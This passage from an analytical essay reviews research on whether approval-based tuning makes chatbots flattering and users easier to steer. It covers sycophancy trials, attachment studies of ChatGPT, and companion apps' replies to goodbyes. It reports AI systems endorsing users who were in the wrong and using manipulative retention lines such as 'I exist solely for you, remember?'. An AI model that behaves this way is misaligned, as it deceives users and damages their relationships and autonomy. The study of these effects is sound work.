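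The company could send the same messages to both versions to compare their manner, and use the logs to see whether users' subjects, opinions and phrasing became more alike. On a companion platform, it should also measure how strongly the replies follow each user's mood. It could do all this without publishing private conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson, for example, worked with Microsoft's logs and reported only averages over more than 200 users.

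Researchers outside the companies could test part of this process. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers. This could show whether people who read more uniform replies start to write more alike, but the researchers would have to decide how to alter the replies without knowing what a company's users would have favoured in their pooled votes.

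## Experiments on whether approved replies make people easier to steer

People can talk to chatbots in increasingly similar ways without becoming easier to influence. The argument that approval makes them easier to influence starts from the idea that approval selects replies that please people. They come to trust the chatbot or grow attached to it, and then follow its advice and give in to its requests more readily. Because one model serves everyone, a tactic that works on some users soon reaches the rest.

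Researchers have tested parts of this argument by randomly assigning people to different replies or chatbots. These trials can show how a pleasing reply affects its reader, but they cannot show whether users' votes led to that reply, because they did not compare chatbots trained with and without those votes.

### Flattering advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers judge who was at fault in a dispute. Readers had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong.

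In the third trial, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the chatbot's instructions in a preprint with the same title. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the flattering version, in points on scales that run up to seven.

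| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI (801 people) | Live chat about their own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
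| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A single flattering exchange therefore made people surer of themselves, less willing to apologise, and more inclined to like and trust its source. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism. One reason may be that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

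The trials compared flattery with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from the disapproval. People told that their behaviour was morally unacceptable may trust the chatbot less than they would trust a tactful one. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. A company choosing among a chatbot's ordinary replies will mostly be choosing between milder alternatives, so each choice should have a smaller effect.

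### How a harmful reply can win the vote

A reward model trained on these participants' ratings would favour flattery. In the live chats, the margin of error implies that ratings of quality varied by about 1.4 points within each group. If those ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the flattered group would rate the chatbot higher than one from the criticised group about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60/40 split in the earlier example, so each round of tuning on such ratings could make flattery more common.

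The company would not see the harm in the votes. The user has just heard that they were right, so they have no reason to mark the reply down. The friend who never gets an apology isn't in the conversation to vote. If the friendship fades months later, the user may not connect that with advice that seemed sensible at the time.

Current models flatter users, as one would expect from this kind of selection. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for advice, counting only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's actions. Human advisers had endorsed the actions 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. On 2,000 posts in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Because every post had that verdict, any disagreement with the readers counted as flattery, but the researchers report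 similar results when crowdworkers supplied the verdicts.

They argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards flattery. But they did not compare the same model before and after such training, so the survey of models can't show how much of the flattery comes from approval. Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence on that point.

### Influence without extra trust

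The next step in the argument is that trust makes a chatbot's advice more effective. In the second trial, which partly tests this, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had written the same text. People trusted the supposed human more, by about half a point for competence and a full point for morals, and said they would be more likely to ask for advice again. But flattery from the supposed human did not have a significantly greater effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

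Telling people they were reading an AI's words lowered their opinion of the adviser but left its influence about the same. If trust were the main source of that influence, the reply attributed to a human should have influenced people more. The trial does not support the idea that lowering trust protects people, though it may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. But the researchers did not randomly assign that perception, and someone may call a reply objective because they find it convincing.

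Flattery also tends to push people further in a direction they already favour, so a chatbot that flatters both sides of a quarrel doesn't lead them to a common view. To steer people in the usual sense, the chatbot would have to get them to do or believe something they otherwise wouldn't.

A chatbot may be able to steer people without flattering them. Cheng and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot has to contradict the user to do this.

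In the trials about quarrels, the flattery was itself the advice, so they can't show whether the trust a chatbot earns by flattering people carries over to a new subject. A more direct test would assign people to a flattering or a frank chatbot for a week, then have both chatbots recommend the same unfamiliar product or charity. If more people followed the flattering chatbot's recommendation, their trust would have carried over.

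### Attachment to ChatGPT over weeks

Attachment presumably takes longer to develop than trust in one piece of advice. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for attachment in two studies of ChatGPT. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automatic classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. It concentrated on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of them with people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

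Heavy users' conversations contained more emotional signs, but a small minority accounted for much of the difference. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users almost never showed a given sign, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. In a survey of 4,076 people, heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though most did not.

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less common, but they increased in a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the increase.

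The second study, a controlled trial by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. It reports results for 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days, out of 2,539 who had joined. Participants had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, to talk to a version with a neutral voice, or to talk to one with an engaging voice, whose instructions made it more expressive and responsive. They also assigned participants to discuss personal subjects, impersonal ones, or anything they liked.

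The engaging voice is the trial's closest equivalent to a more pleasing chatbot. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with it, compared with 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. But after allowing for time spent, emotional dependence on a five-point scale was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice. Both voice groups were also very slightly less lonely than the text group.

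These estimates may leave out some of the harm. They adjust for how long people talked, which the voice itself affected, so they exclude any effect the voice had by keeping people talking. More than 60% of participants also did not finish the study, and those who stayed may have reacted differently from those who left.

The subject of conversation had small effects too. After again accounting for time, people assigned to personal subjects ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than those who chose their own subjects, but 0.06 points less dependent. So more personal conversation doesn't necessarily mean more dependence, at least over a month.

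The more worrying results concern how much people chose to use ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. Heavy use may isolate people, or isolated people may turn to a chatbot. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising, so time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that change. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust at the end, when dependence could already have increased it.

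Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the trial. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. Neither study tested whether dependent users were more likely to follow ChatGPT's advice. The questionnaire measured feelings such as distress at being separated from the chatbot, which may or may not make a person compliant.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

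Companion apps have an interest in keeping users talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how chatbots on six apps reply when a user says goodbye. The abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges the researchers sent a scripted goodbye, and two of them judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative.

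They counted 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, a mental wellness app, had none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which some people would consider just affectionate. Other tactics, such as refusing to let the user go, were harder to excuse.

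These replies may have nothing to do with votes. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions, or unintended side effects. Chai has openly trained a filter on whether users continue writing, yet of the five apps that gave manipulative replies, it did so least often. On Meta AI, hearts had the opposite effect and made the assistant say goodbye too often.

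To measure the tactics' effects, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, and then send a scripted goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate trial, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others.

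| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says they are not going | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer before the user leaves | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
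| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The paper reports an increase of up to 14 times, a ratio that is large because people sent almost no messages after a neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing kept them talking for another 82 seconds and about three messages. Curiosity explained this tactic's effect, while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry. Enjoyment explained none of the increases.

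The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, perhaps from the habit of being courteous to other people. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" An app that treats writing back as approval would count the manipulative reply as a success in all of these conversations. Training on that signal could encourage such tactics even if nobody liked them.

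The tactic that kept people longest, promising one more thing, didn't need attachment. In another trial with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Appeals to guilt might work better after months of bonding, but 15 minutes is too short to test that. So far, the goodbye trials show that a chatbot can delay people who hardly know it, a much weaker influence than changing their opinions or purchases.

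### Whether approval could select good companions

Approval may instead favour chatbots that are good for people. Users can reward patience, humour and competent advice as easily as flattery. They can also leave a chatbot more easily than a social network, because switching doesn't cut them off from their friends. If a companion accepts whatever its users say, they can also talk to it about their worry that they use it too much. If people notice manipulation and warn each other, the apps that treat users well should outcompete the others.

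Some of the evidence fits this view. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness, and people in the goodbye trials strongly objected when a chatbot described grabbing their arm or claimed to exist only for them. Many ChatGPT users complained about GPT-4o's flattery within days. In Chai's tests, the filter that lengthened chats most did not keep the most new users. A company that wants people to come back therefore has some reason to avoid tactics that only prolong a chat.

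But people can punish an app only for manipulation they notice and dislike. In the table, the promise of one more thing kept people talking longest and barely affected their wish to leave the app or criticise it, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Competition may therefore eliminate clumsy manipulation and leave the more effective kind. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, but not that doing so wins customers. It is only weak evidence that reputation restrains apps, because it is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time of the study.

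Flattering advice is even harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering and the critical chatbots as objective about equally often. Someone who hears every day that they are right may believe the chatbot is helping, and may be less likely to suspect a problem than someone who overuses an app. They could then recommend the flattering app to others instead of warning them about it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can recognize the flattery, and propose testing warnings and lessons that prepare users for it.

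The two sides also rely on evidence from different timescales. People preferred flattery after one conversation, and they only estimated whether they would return. Complaints about GPT-4o came after repeated use. A trial that gave people a frank or a flattering companion for several months, and let them switch, would show which reaction lasts. Researchers should also ask how the participants' friends and partners are doing, since they may bear some of the harm.

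### Whether similar conversations add anything

The evidence so far concerns pleasing or manipulative replies, which could influence people even if every conversation were different. To show that homogenisation itself makes people easier to steer, researchers would have to separate its effect from the effects of flattery and of how many people the replies reach.

A small effect can matter when a chatbot has many users. Phang and colleagues reported that more than 400 million people a week used ChatGPT in early 2025. If a recommendation changed the choice of one user in 1,000, it would change 400,000 choices, even if each person heard it in different words. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery affected people with a wide range of ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, so a company could use one tactic on nearly everyone with some success.

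Similar replies could make people's mistakes coincide. Suppose five friends each ask a chatbot about the same claim, and each answer has a 20% chance of misleading its reader. If the answers are independent, the chance that most of the group is misled is about 6%. If all five get the same answer and react to it in the same way, the chance is 20%. On average, one friend in five is misled in both cases, so no one has become easier to mislead, but the group is more likely to lack a majority that can correct the others.

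This matters to someone trying to win a vote, which depends on majorities, but hardly at all to someone selling subscriptions one at a time. Sharing an answer can also make it less likely that most of the group is misled. If each answer has a 60% chance of misleading its reader, independent answers mislead most of the group 68% of the time, while a shared answer does so 60% of the time.

Similar replies may even make each person harder to persuade, because a message that suits everyone moderately well can be less effective than one written for a particular reader. De Freitas and colleagues cite research by Matz and colleagues (2024) on personalised persuasion and warn that chatbots could tailor emotional appeals to each user. A chatbot that did so could be more dangerous than one that gave everyone similar replies.

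In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had about twice the effect on how right participants felt in imagined quarrels, where they read one of a few fixed texts, as it did in live chats, where every conversation was different. This difference can't be attributed to the uniformity of the texts, because people in the live chats were also judging their own behaviour, which they knew far more about, and had eight rounds in which to disagree.

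A better experiment would assign whole groups to conditions, because the effects of similarity may appear only when members compare what they have heard. In half of the groups, everyone would get the same reply. In the rest, each member would get a different reply of equal length, warmth and accuracy. Half of the groups in each condition would get flattering replies, and the other half would get frank ones. Everyone would then get the same poor recommendation and discuss it with their group before deciding. Each person would hear from the chatbot equally often, to keep its reach constant.

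If 30% of people in the flattered groups followed the recommendation and 20% in the frank groups did, whether or not the replies within a group were the same, flattery would account for the whole difference. If instead 30% followed it in groups with identical replies and 20% in groups with varied ones, whatever the tone, similarity alone would have made people easier to steer. The researchers should also count how many groups reached a bad decision, since similarity could increase that number even if the average person was no easier to persuade.
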